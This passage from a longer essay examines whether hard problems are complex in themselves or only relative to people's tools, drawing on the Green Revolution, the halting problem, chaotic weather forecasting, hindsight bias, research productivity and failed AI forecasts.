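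Plant breeders had already found a solution. In Mexico, the American agronomist Norman Borlaug had crossed local wheats with a short Japanese variety to produce plants with stiff stalks that could hold up much heavier heads of grain. Indian scientists, including M. S. Swaminathan, were testing these wheats by 1963, four years before the Paddocks' book. In 1966 India bought 18,000 tonnes of the seed. That year the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a short rice with similar advantages.

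The new varieties needed water and fertiliser, and farmers needed a reason to pay for both. The Indian government expanded irrigation and fertiliser supply, set up a corporation to buy and store grain, and guaranteed minimum prices. The figures below are rounded from Indian government statistics and censuses, except the latest population figure, which is an estimate. The first two columns are census years, because starting from a drought year would exaggerate the change.

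| | 1960–61 | 1980–81 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 439 million | 683 million | about 1.44 billion |
| Wheat harvest (million tonnes) | 11 | 36 | 113 |
| Wheat yield (tonnes per hectare) | 0.85 | 1.63 | 3.6 |
| Rice harvest (million tonnes) | 35 | 54 | 138 |
| Rice yield (tonnes per hectare) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| All food grains (million tonnes) | 82 | 130 | 332 |

India's population grew by roughly 150 million between 1968 and 1980, and the increase passed Ehrlich's figure of 200 million a few years later, without the mass starvation he had predicted. Grain production grew only slightly faster than the population, from about 187 kilograms per person in 1960–61 to 190 in 1980–81. The large increase per person came later.

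Critics point to several harms. In *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991), Vandana Shiva blamed the new farming for damaged soils, lost crop varieties and social conflict in Punjab, the state that adopted it most fully. Farmers there have pumped out groundwater much faster than rain replaces it. The early gains went mainly to regions with irrigation and to farmers who could afford the inputs. Wheat and rice also displaced other crops. The harvest of pulses such as lentils and chickpeas, an important source of protein, fell from about 13 million tonnes in 1960–61 to 11 million in 1980–81.

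Larger harvests did not end hunger. In India's 2019–21 national health survey, about 35% of children under five were too short for their age, a common sign of long-term undernourishment. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve when food is available if they have no way to get it. The new seeds did not address that problem directly.

### What made the problems tractable

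Each problem became tractable, at least in part, through a different main cause, though none of the causes worked alone.

| Problem | Main cause | Also needed | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry of the stars | Instrument: the spectroscope | Laboratory comparisons, and later atomic theory | A model of the sun's interior that fits all the data |
| Orbit of Mars | Representation: the ellipse and the equal-areas rule | Tycho's measurements | The force, until Newton |
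| Shapes of proteins | Computing power, used to train a neural network | A public archive, gene sequencing and a regular contest | How proteins fold, and several kinds of structure |
| Feeding India | Institutions that spread new seeds and paid for grain | Plant breeding, water and fertiliser | Undernourishment and falling groundwater |

The classification is rough. One could credit AlphaFold's success mainly to the institutions that collected and shared the structures, since no amount of computing power would have helped a network with nothing to learn from. Similarly, Kepler might have settled for a circular orbit if Tycho's instruments had been as imprecise as Ptolemy's.

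In Ashby's terms, complexity depends on the system, the observer, the tools and the task. Kirchhoff and Bunsen made Comte's question easier to answer by changing only the tools. The sun's composition and the information in its light were the same in 1861 as in 1835.

Kepler's discovery is harder to classify, because finding a shorter description can be mistaken for reducing complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a table of Mars's positions stayed the same when Kepler found a shorter description of it than anyone had before. He showed that the table had always been simpler than astronomers' methods made it look. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of people mistaking complexity in their notation for complexity in the world.

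For proteins, both the tools and the task changed. Levinthal asked how a chain folds into its shape under the laws of physics alone. AlphaFold instead predicts the shape a chain will probably have, using thousands of known structures and related proteins from other species. This extra information makes the task easier, much as knowing the seed makes a pseudorandom file easy to predict, so AlphaFold's success does not show that Levinthal's question was easy.

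In India, people changed the farming system. At 1960–61 wheat yields, the 1980–81 harvest would have needed nearly twice as much land as farmers used. So Ehrlich and the Paddocks may have been roughly right about what the farming of the early 1960s could support, and wrong to assume that it would stay much the same. Comte's question about what stars are made of had an answer that people could not change, but food supply depends on what governments and farmers do next, so it is much riskier to call a food problem hopeless. The solution also made the food system more complex, in the sense of having more interacting parts. The system now depends on seed companies, fertiliser plants, electric pumps, price guarantees and government warehouses, and it feeds far more people than the simpler one did.

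## Difficulties that better tools do not remove

People made progress on all four of those problems. For some other problems, mathematicians have proved that no tool will ever be good enough. These proofs are the strongest evidence for absolute complexity, and the strictest of them is about computer programs.

### Whether a program will ever stop

Some programs stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run for ever. A program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that none does, and mathematicians tried for centuries to prove or disprove this without success. A program that could determine whether any given program stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other questions.

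Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no such program can exist. The usual modern proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has written the program, and call it H. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. The text of a program is a string of symbols like any other, so a program can take its own text as input.
3. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
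4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops on this input, D runs for ever. If H answers that D runs for ever, D stops.
5. H gives a wrong answer either way, so it can't be the program described in step 1.

This proof holds regardless of H's speed, memory or author. The theorem applies to any observer that a computer could simulate, which includes every person and machine if the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true.

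But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and a different program might well give the right answer about D. We can also easily find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. There is even a general method if memory is limited, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state will repeat itself for ever. But this method is useless in practice, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

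### A game that needs exponential time

A version of Turing's argument with a time limit shows that some solvable problems are unavoidably slow. One such problem is to decide whether a program n symbols long stops within 2^n steps when given its own text. We can solve it by running the program for 2^n steps. Suppose that H could solve it in polynomial time. D, built as before, does almost nothing except run H. If H's output for D were "no", D would therefore stop long before the limit, as long as n was large enough, and we can make n larger by adding blank lines to D's text. If the output were "yes", D would run for ever. H would be wrong in both cases, so no polynomial-time method can solve the problem correctly for every program.

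*Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) extended this kind of limit to chess. It considered whether White can force a win from a given position on a board of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. The proof shows how to translate any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in exponential time, including the one about programs, into a chess position that White can win exactly when the answer is yes. The translation is quick, so a fast method for chess would give a fast method for the question about programs, and no such method exists. This result is stronger than any for the travelling salesman problem, which most experts believe is hard, though nobody has proved it.

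Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result depends on leaving out a rule of ordinary chess that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. With the rule, games are short enough for a computer to search using a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has proved that any problem solvable with that much memory needs more than polynomial time.

Fraenkel used the game of nim to reject the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but a player can easily win from most positions by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of ones in each column. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Taking two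 counters from the first heap leaves 001, 100 and 101, with two ones in the left column, none in the middle and two on the right.

### What the proofs leave open

The chess theorem describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, so it implies nothing about the ordinary 8 × 8 board. In principle, a table could list the best move in every position of ordinary chess. People have built such tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, but a table for the whole game would need more than 10^40 entries. *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, takes the theorem as evidence that a "large, hard core of tactics" in chess will always resist simple analysis. That may well be true of ordinary chess, but the theorem does not prove it.

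One player can also be far better than another even when neither is perfect. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016 rated 3358. The standard rating formula predicts that Komodo would take about 94% of the points against him.

The writer Ramez Naam doubted that AI systems could rapidly make themselves more intelligent, because many real problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. Gwern replies that proofs of hardness usually concern a general method that must find the exact answer even in the worst case, and that people rarely need all of that. In one instance of the travelling salesman problem, people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. In another, with 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible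 length. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way.

Many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. An anonymous commenter, lazygraduatestudent, who claims to study complexity theory, makes this point in a discussion of Gwern's essay, while accepting its caveats. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a list of claims about advanced AI, goes too far in similarly claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities.

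Breaking encryption, for example, is believed to be hard for most keys, and a nearly correct key is no help because even one wrong bit makes decryption fail. But this difficulty is still a conjecture, as are many of the other limits that matter in practice. The limits that have been proven mostly concern worst cases that people can avoid.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The commenter's own example of a hard problem was predicting a chaotic system. Such a system can follow exact rules with no randomness, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If somebody measures the starting state with an error δ, and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time t is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some larger size, Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

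t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

- t is how far ahead the forecast remains useful.
- δ is the error in the measurement of the starting state.
- Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
- λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, so that λ is (ln 2)/1.5, or about 0.46 per day. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found similar doubling times, about 33 to 37 hours, in several AI weather models. If the measured temperatures are off by 0.1 degrees and the forecast becomes useless when it is off by 10, then Δ/δ is 100 and the horizon is about 10 days. Each time the measurements become a thousand times more accurate, the horizon grows by only (ln 1,000)/0.46, or about 15 days.

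Forecasting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would require a starting error about 10^73 times smaller than the final error. No thermometer could be that accurate, because temperature is an average over moving molecules and is not defined that precisely. A faster computer would not help either, because it can't make the starting measurements more accurate.

Weather forecasters may face a fixed limit that no instrument could extend, although the formula implies that they could reach any horizon by measuring accurately enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. Better measurements leave only smaller errors, which grow faster, so each improvement adds less time to the forecast than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later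 one added half as much as the one before, all of them together would never add more than ten days. Specialists call this the real butterfly effect.

### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are somewhat longer. One study estimated a limit of about 15 days in the mid-latitudes if starting errors fell to a tenth of their present size. More detailed simulations gave 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some random errors, extends the limit to about 23 days.

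*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning weather models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. They learn from about 40 years of weather records, although one earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would require about 10^30 years of them. That estimate greatly overstated the difficulty of the task.

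Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, GraphCast, to question the two-week limit. They took weather records for 61 dates in 2020 and adjusted these starting states to make GraphCast's forecasts fit what had actually happened over up to 32 days. The resulting forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and showed some skill until day 33. They think the most natural explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable at least that far ahead and that small-scale errors affect it only weakly.

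Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the outcome. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. They reduced its error at four days by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21%. To fit windows longer than 14 days, they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers because the adjustments became too fine for 32 bits. This is expected in a chaotic system, where forecasting further ahead requires more digits.

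Another reason for caution is that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow most quickly. They tested this on a simplified model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on occasional readings of the slow variables predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on everything, but only the network trained on everything had anything like the butterfly effect.

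They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward by different amounts of time. Forecasts from the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the more accurate models learn how small motions affect large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. Slow error growth in such a model is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim's case has to depend on how closely their forecasts matched real weather, and they used hindsight to get that match.

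Machine learning has so far improved weather forecasts, greatly reduced the computation they need, and given people some reason to doubt the two-week limit. It has not produced reliable forecasts of the weather on a particular day a month ahead. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models now rival physics-based ones at probabilistic forecasts up to about a month ahead. The AI models can do worse on record-breaking extremes, which their training data do not contain.

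### Predicting averages

Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on 1 March 2060, but it is easy to forecast that July will be warmer there than January. Averages over many years depend much less on today's weather than on sunlight, the oceans and greenhouse gases. Climate scientists therefore use coarse-graining, which Beucler and colleagues explain as estimating how the statistics of the weather will change, without trying to predict any particular day.

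Climate projection avoids the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, but there are no detailed weather records from a world with the greenhouse gas levels of 2100. Beucler and colleagues therefore doubt that an AI model could learn from observations alone how the climate would respond. The model would also need to draw on physics.

Averages do not help with every system that has many parts. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, illustrated this with billiards. A physicist can calculate the path of one ball and, with more trouble, of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation is too much work. With millions of balls on a huge table, some questions become easier again, such as how many balls hit a stretch of cushion each second on average. A life insurance company can likewise predict roughly how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But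 averaging works only if the balls move in a disorderly way. If somebody lines them up and sends them along parallel paths, they never collide, and the usual averages are wrong.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, called the table with millions of balls a case of disorganized complexity. He contrasted it with organized complexity, in which many factors depend on one another in a structured way. His examples included the price of wheat, the ageing of the body and the behaviour of a labour union. Such problems have too many variables for the methods that work on one ball, and their structure also rules out the statistics that work on millions.

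Weaver wrote that science must learn to deal with problems of organized complexity within 50 years. He expected much of the progress to come from electronic computers and from teams drawn from several sciences, like those that had planned Atlantic convoys during the war. He was partly right. Biologists had a good answer to one of his questions, "What is a gene?", within two decades, but people still argue about another, how to stabilize a currency. Since both are problems of organized complexity, that kind of complexity alone does not explain why social problems have been so hard to solve.

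### Hayek on prediction

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that the social sciences faced a more lasting limit. In his 1964 essay *The theory of complex phenomena*, he argued that scientists who study such phenomena can usually predict only patterns, not particular events. For example, an economist can predict that a rent ceiling far below the market rate will cause a shortage of flats, but not which families will fail to find one. An introduction to a reprint of the essay compares this with chaos theory, which lets researchers predict when a system will behave chaotically but not its exact state.

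Hayek also argued that people could learn little about a collection of computers from statistics if they did not know what programs the computers were running. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he added that economists can measure only some of the facts that matter, and may favour a theory because it concerns the measurable ones. His example was the theory that unemployment depends on total demand for goods and services. He believed this theory was false, though he acknowledged that it was probably the only explanation of widespread unemployment with strong quantitative evidence.

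Part of this limit depends on the observer's tools. Shops and banks now record purchases in far more detail than any economist could obtain in 1974. But *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, distinguishes a lack of data from an incomplete theory. A theory may be too incomplete to yield a precise prediction even if all the data were available.

In this respect, an economy is much like the weather, where people can also predict patterns further ahead than particular events. A clearer difference is that people's reactions to an economic forecast can change the outcome. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecaster therefore also has to predict the effect of the forecast.

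### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, argued that public policy problems differ in kind from those of science and engineering. They called them "wicked" problems, in contrast to "tame" ones such as solving an equation. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because how people describe it depends on what they think should be done about it. If poverty is a lack of income, the answer may be cash payments, but if it is a lack of skills, the answer may be training. Work on a wicked problem has no definite end, and there is no final test of whether a solution worked, because its effects may continue for generations. Planners also can't experiment freely, since a city that has built a motorway through a neighbourhood can't simply restore what was there.

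A problem's wickedness is separate from its computational complexity. Chess on an n × n board provably needs exponential time, but it is tame in Rittel and Webber's sense because everybody agrees on what counts as checkmate. A village deciding whether to close a road may have only two options and still face a wicked problem, because residents disagree about what a good outcome would be.

One reply is that people can greatly reduce a problem without solving it completely. Nobody has fully solved road safety, and people disagree about how much speed and convenience to give up for it. Yet deaths on the roads of Great Britain fell from almost 8,000 in 1966 to about 1,600 in 2024, while the number of vehicles roughly tripled. Seat belts, safer cars, better roads and drink-driving laws all contributed. For this kind of progress, people need to agree that fewer deaths are better, but not on when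 to stop. The same was true of growing more food in India. This reply is weaker when people disagree about which direction is better.

Another reply is that some of the difficulty is disagreement about aims, which is not the same as complexity. Suppose a town is considering a bypass. Drivers want shorter journeys, residents want less noise, and shopkeepers want to keep the passing trade. Even with the same perfect forecast of its effects, they could still disagree about whether to build it. In Ashby's terms, they have not settled the task, so the problem has no single level of complexity. A better traffic model could help correct a shopkeeper's overestimate of the lost trade, but it could not determine how to weigh that trade against a quieter street.

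Disagreements about aims are hard to separate from disagreements about facts. When nobody can predict the effects of a policy with confidence, people can choose whichever prediction supports what they already want. A dispute about aims then looks like a dispute about how a complex system works, and the participants may ask for more research when they need a vote or a compromise.

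## Whether people overestimate the complexity of modern problems

People who ask for more research often add that the modern world has become too complex for the old answers. Project Syndicate's *Escaping the Global Complexity Trap* goes further, arguing that growing complexity is creating "a world that no one understands in detail" and may prove unmanageable. Complaints like this usually combine three claims:

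- The world has more interacting parts than it used to.
- Its problems are harder for people to solve, even with the tools they have now.
- Its problems are beyond people altogether.

The first claim is mostly true. Almost nobody used the internet in 1990, and about six billion people do now. The other two claims are about relative complexity, so they also depend on people's tools, which have improved. It is also not new for people to live in a world that nobody understands in detail. Factories were making millions of pencils in 1958, when Leonard Read argued in his essay *I, Pencil* that no single person knew how to make one, because the loggers, graphite miners and lacquer makers each knew only their own part of the work.

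Many tasks have also become simpler. Neil Kay, in *The World is Getting More Complex*, doubts that running a supertanker with a small crew and push-button controls is more complex than sailing an eighteenth-century ship. As a crude test, he suggests adding up the years of training and experience that each crew needs. As a teenager, Kay worked with an old cooper who had served a nine-year apprenticeship to learn to make barrels, a job machines now mostly do. When a reader objected that the complexity had moved into the machines, Kay explained that he meant the complexity of using a thing, not of its inner workings. A supertanker may be simpler for its crew to run but far more complex for the shipyard to build. Kay therefore thinks that anyone who calls the modern world more complex should have to answer "whose modern world?"

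### Whether people used to be in control

Marco Giancotti, in *Are We Losing Control?*, accepts that the world has changed and now changes faster. But he thinks people can't be losing control of it, because they never had control. His main example is climate change. He argues that it was already a global problem, though nobody knew it yet, when Jesse Fell managed to burn anthracite, a hard coal, on an open grate in 1808. He also argues that it would have been no easier to solve in 1890, because it would have needed the same international cooperation as today.

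Giancotti has a similar answer to the complaint that change is now too fast. He argues that change was also too fast for the poor of 1800, who were unprepared for the industrial revolution, and for South Americans in 1500, who were unprepared for the Europeans. He suspects that people are now more aware of their helplessness because more of them can learn about large problems and take part in decisions.

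This is a good reason to stop talking about losing control, but it doesn't show that today's problems are no harder than old ones. Someone who can't lift 200 kilograms can't lift 300 either, but 300 is still heavier. The claim that people never had control is also too sweeping, because control comes in degrees and varies by task. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, and today fewer than four in a hundred do. Giancotti allows for this when he writes that people have, if anything, become better at handling complexity. If so, the opposite of the second claim is true for some very important problems.

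Josh Kerbel, who teaches American intelligence officers and diplomats, takes the opposite view in *It's true, the world always has been complex — but not like this*, published in The Hill. When he tells a class that today's complexity is unprecedented, somebody usually replies that the world has always been complex. Kerbel thinks this reply is dangerous because it lets officials carry on as before. He uses "complexity" to mean the connections between people and places, and the speed at which goods, information and ideas travel along them. He argues that during the Cold War the United States faced one main opponent in a largely military contest, and only governments, companies and perhaps a few very rich people could broadcast. Now anyone with a phone can reach millions, and people asked to name the main threat give many overlapping answers.

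Kerbel has good evidence for the first claim, because the number of people who can broadcast is a matter of record and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. He has much less for the second. His comparison covers only the Cold War, and a contest with one main opponent can still be very hard to manage. When American officials were considering an invasion of Cuba in October 1962, they did not know that Soviet forces there already had tactical nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, found out in 1992. Kerbel calls the Cold War "highly bounded", which is easier to do knowing that it ended without a nuclear war.

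### How hindsight simplifies old problems

Giancotti suggests that old times seem simple because we know how they turned out. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was.

The classic experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to judge from the descriptions how likely each of four outcomes was. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event ended. Each of these four was told a different outcome, so three of them were told a false one. The table gives the average estimates of one set of 100 students, with 20 in each group.

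| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

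In a second experiment, he told students an ending but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not been told the ending. In a third, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who did not.

Fischhoff was measuring judgments of probability, but another of his results suggests a link to complexity. The description of the war contained 12 facts, and the students rated the relevance of each on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8 on average, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Somebody trying to predict the war has to consider all 12 facts and how they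 might interact, but somebody who knows the outcome can pick out the few that seem to explain it and treat the rest as detail. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one might have got lost. A commentary printed with the 2003 reprint quotes a similar observation by Woods and colleagues, that accident reviewers who know the outcome tend to simplify the situation the staff faced.

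Hindsight could therefore make the past look simpler than the present even if problems are no more complex now. We remember the Cuban missile crisis knowing how it ended, but today's crises are unresolved, so we can imagine many outcomes. They may also look simple in sixty years. The effect should be largest for problems with surprising solutions, because believing an outcome had happened raised the odds Fischhoff's students gave it by a larger proportion when it had seemed less likely.

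But hindsight bias can make people underestimate the complexity of old problems without making them overestimate the complexity of present ones. Someone who thinks today's problems are uniquely hard may be judging them accurately and underestimating how hard past problems were.

The evidence for the bias is also mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is medium by psychologists' standards. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations.

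Other studies found the bias using different methods. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found it both in people's recall of their own earlier estimates and in comparisons between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people misremembered their expectations as closer to the outcome, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes the bias in fields from medical diagnosis to law and reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but its size varies a lot, and none of these studies measured how much it explains the belief that the past was simpler.

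### Progress that takes more effort

Records of research give better evidence on whether problems have become harder, because they don't depend on memory. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argued that inventors have more and more to learn before they can add anything new. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. To do that, Jones replies, "one must first climb up their backs". Inventors can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need to work in teams. In American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, he found all of these trends:

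- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely, per decade, to switch technical fields between one patent and the next.

Cheaper travel and communication could explain the larger teams, but not why inventors started later. Jones also found larger teams and more specialisation behind patents that built on a longer history of earlier patents, but the age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field. He argues that people choose which field to enter, and a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income would lose recruits. Inventors in fields with more to learn therefore specialise more and work in larger teams, rather than studying for longer.

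A field can become harder for one person to master without becoming harder for a team. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn their architecture into a working chip.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort directly (this Jones is Charles, a different economist). They define

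research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

and estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold, so keeping up the same growth took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Depending on how they count the industry's research, the figure is between 8 and 26.

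They found that research productivity fell in most other areas too. For new drugs, research effort rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014, and research productivity fell by a factor of 5. For corn, the effort to improve seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yields grew more slowly. Cotton was an exception only if research on crop protection is counted along with research on seeds.

The figure for chips depends on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues admit that, in some ways, a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. At a doubling every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the next doubling meant adding about three million times as many transistors as it had in 1971. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity had risen more than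 100,000-fold. Percentages are more useful for explaining economic growth, but they don't show that designing a chip has become 18 times as complex.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual reading of such figures. It followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. The relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, while the growth that patents do not explain declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, though, since firms could be patenting smaller ones. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, an online post, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people have also become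 better at finding them, so the rate of progress depends on the balance between the two.

The second claim therefore seems true in a narrower form. In a long-established field, the next improvement of a given percentage often takes more effort than the last, perhaps because people solved the easier problems first. We can't tell from this whether the typical problem is harder now than a century ago.

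### When solutions add to the complexity

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter applied the idea of diminishing returns to whole societies in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). According to Melia's *Peak Complexity*, Tainter argued that societies become more complex to solve problems, for example by dividing up work to feed a growing population. The first steps bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources for each new benefit and create new problems, leaving the society less to spare when the climate changes or invaders arrive. When the Western Roman Empire ran out of profitable conquests, it taxed its own citizens more heavily and debased its currency to pay for its army and public support.

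Melia gives a smaller example from 2022, when thieves took his phone and credit cards while he was cycling across Europe. Replacing the phone was easy, but getting a new SIM card and a working credit card was very difficult. Confirming payments through a customer's phone makes fraud harder, but it also causes much more trouble for a customer who loses both phone and card.

Critics say Tainter defined complexity vaguely, and Melia thinks Tainter's theory can explain collapses only in part. Melia found little published evidence on everyday breakdowns, so he relies mainly on his own experience. But if Tainter's theory is even partly right, some modern problems are complex because of earlier solutions. Melia describes experiments by Leidy Klotz in which most people tried to solve a problem by adding something, even when removing something would have worked better. People who overlook the simpler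 option may well think a problem needs a more complex solution than it does.

### Things people think are simpler than they are

Psychologists have often found that people underestimate the complexity of familiar objects and everyday tasks. We would not expect this if people generally overestimated complexity.

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of the "illusion of explanatory depth". In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because many found they couldn't give the explanations they thought they could. The drop was much smaller, or absent, when people had to name capital cities, describe a procedure or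 retell the plot of a film, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the drop for devices. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out by looking at a device for what they already know.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same drop in 2013 when they asked people to explain how political policies would work, such as a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions. People can therefore underestimate the complexity of modern problems too. The illusion may also help explain why old technology, which people are more familiar with, seems simpler than new technology.

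People also underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. This is weaker evidence about complexity, because a thesis can be late for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, such as the student spending two weeks on something else.

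Experts have underestimated research problems as well. In July 1966, Seymour Papert of MIT wrote *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo outlining how summer workers would build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a picture into likely objects and background, and the final goal was to name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Programs that could reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs arrived only in the 2010s. People see so easily that it was hard to guess how much computation seeing takes. Retellings have exaggerated the plan, though, and the memo did not promise to solve all of vision in one summer. Papert chose the task partly because people could work on separate pieces of it.

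### Forecasts with known outcomes

Dated forecasts are better evidence than memories of what people used to think, because hindsight can't change what somebody has written down. Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In 1958 Herbert Simon, who later wrote *The Architecture of Complexity*, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. That year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen years.

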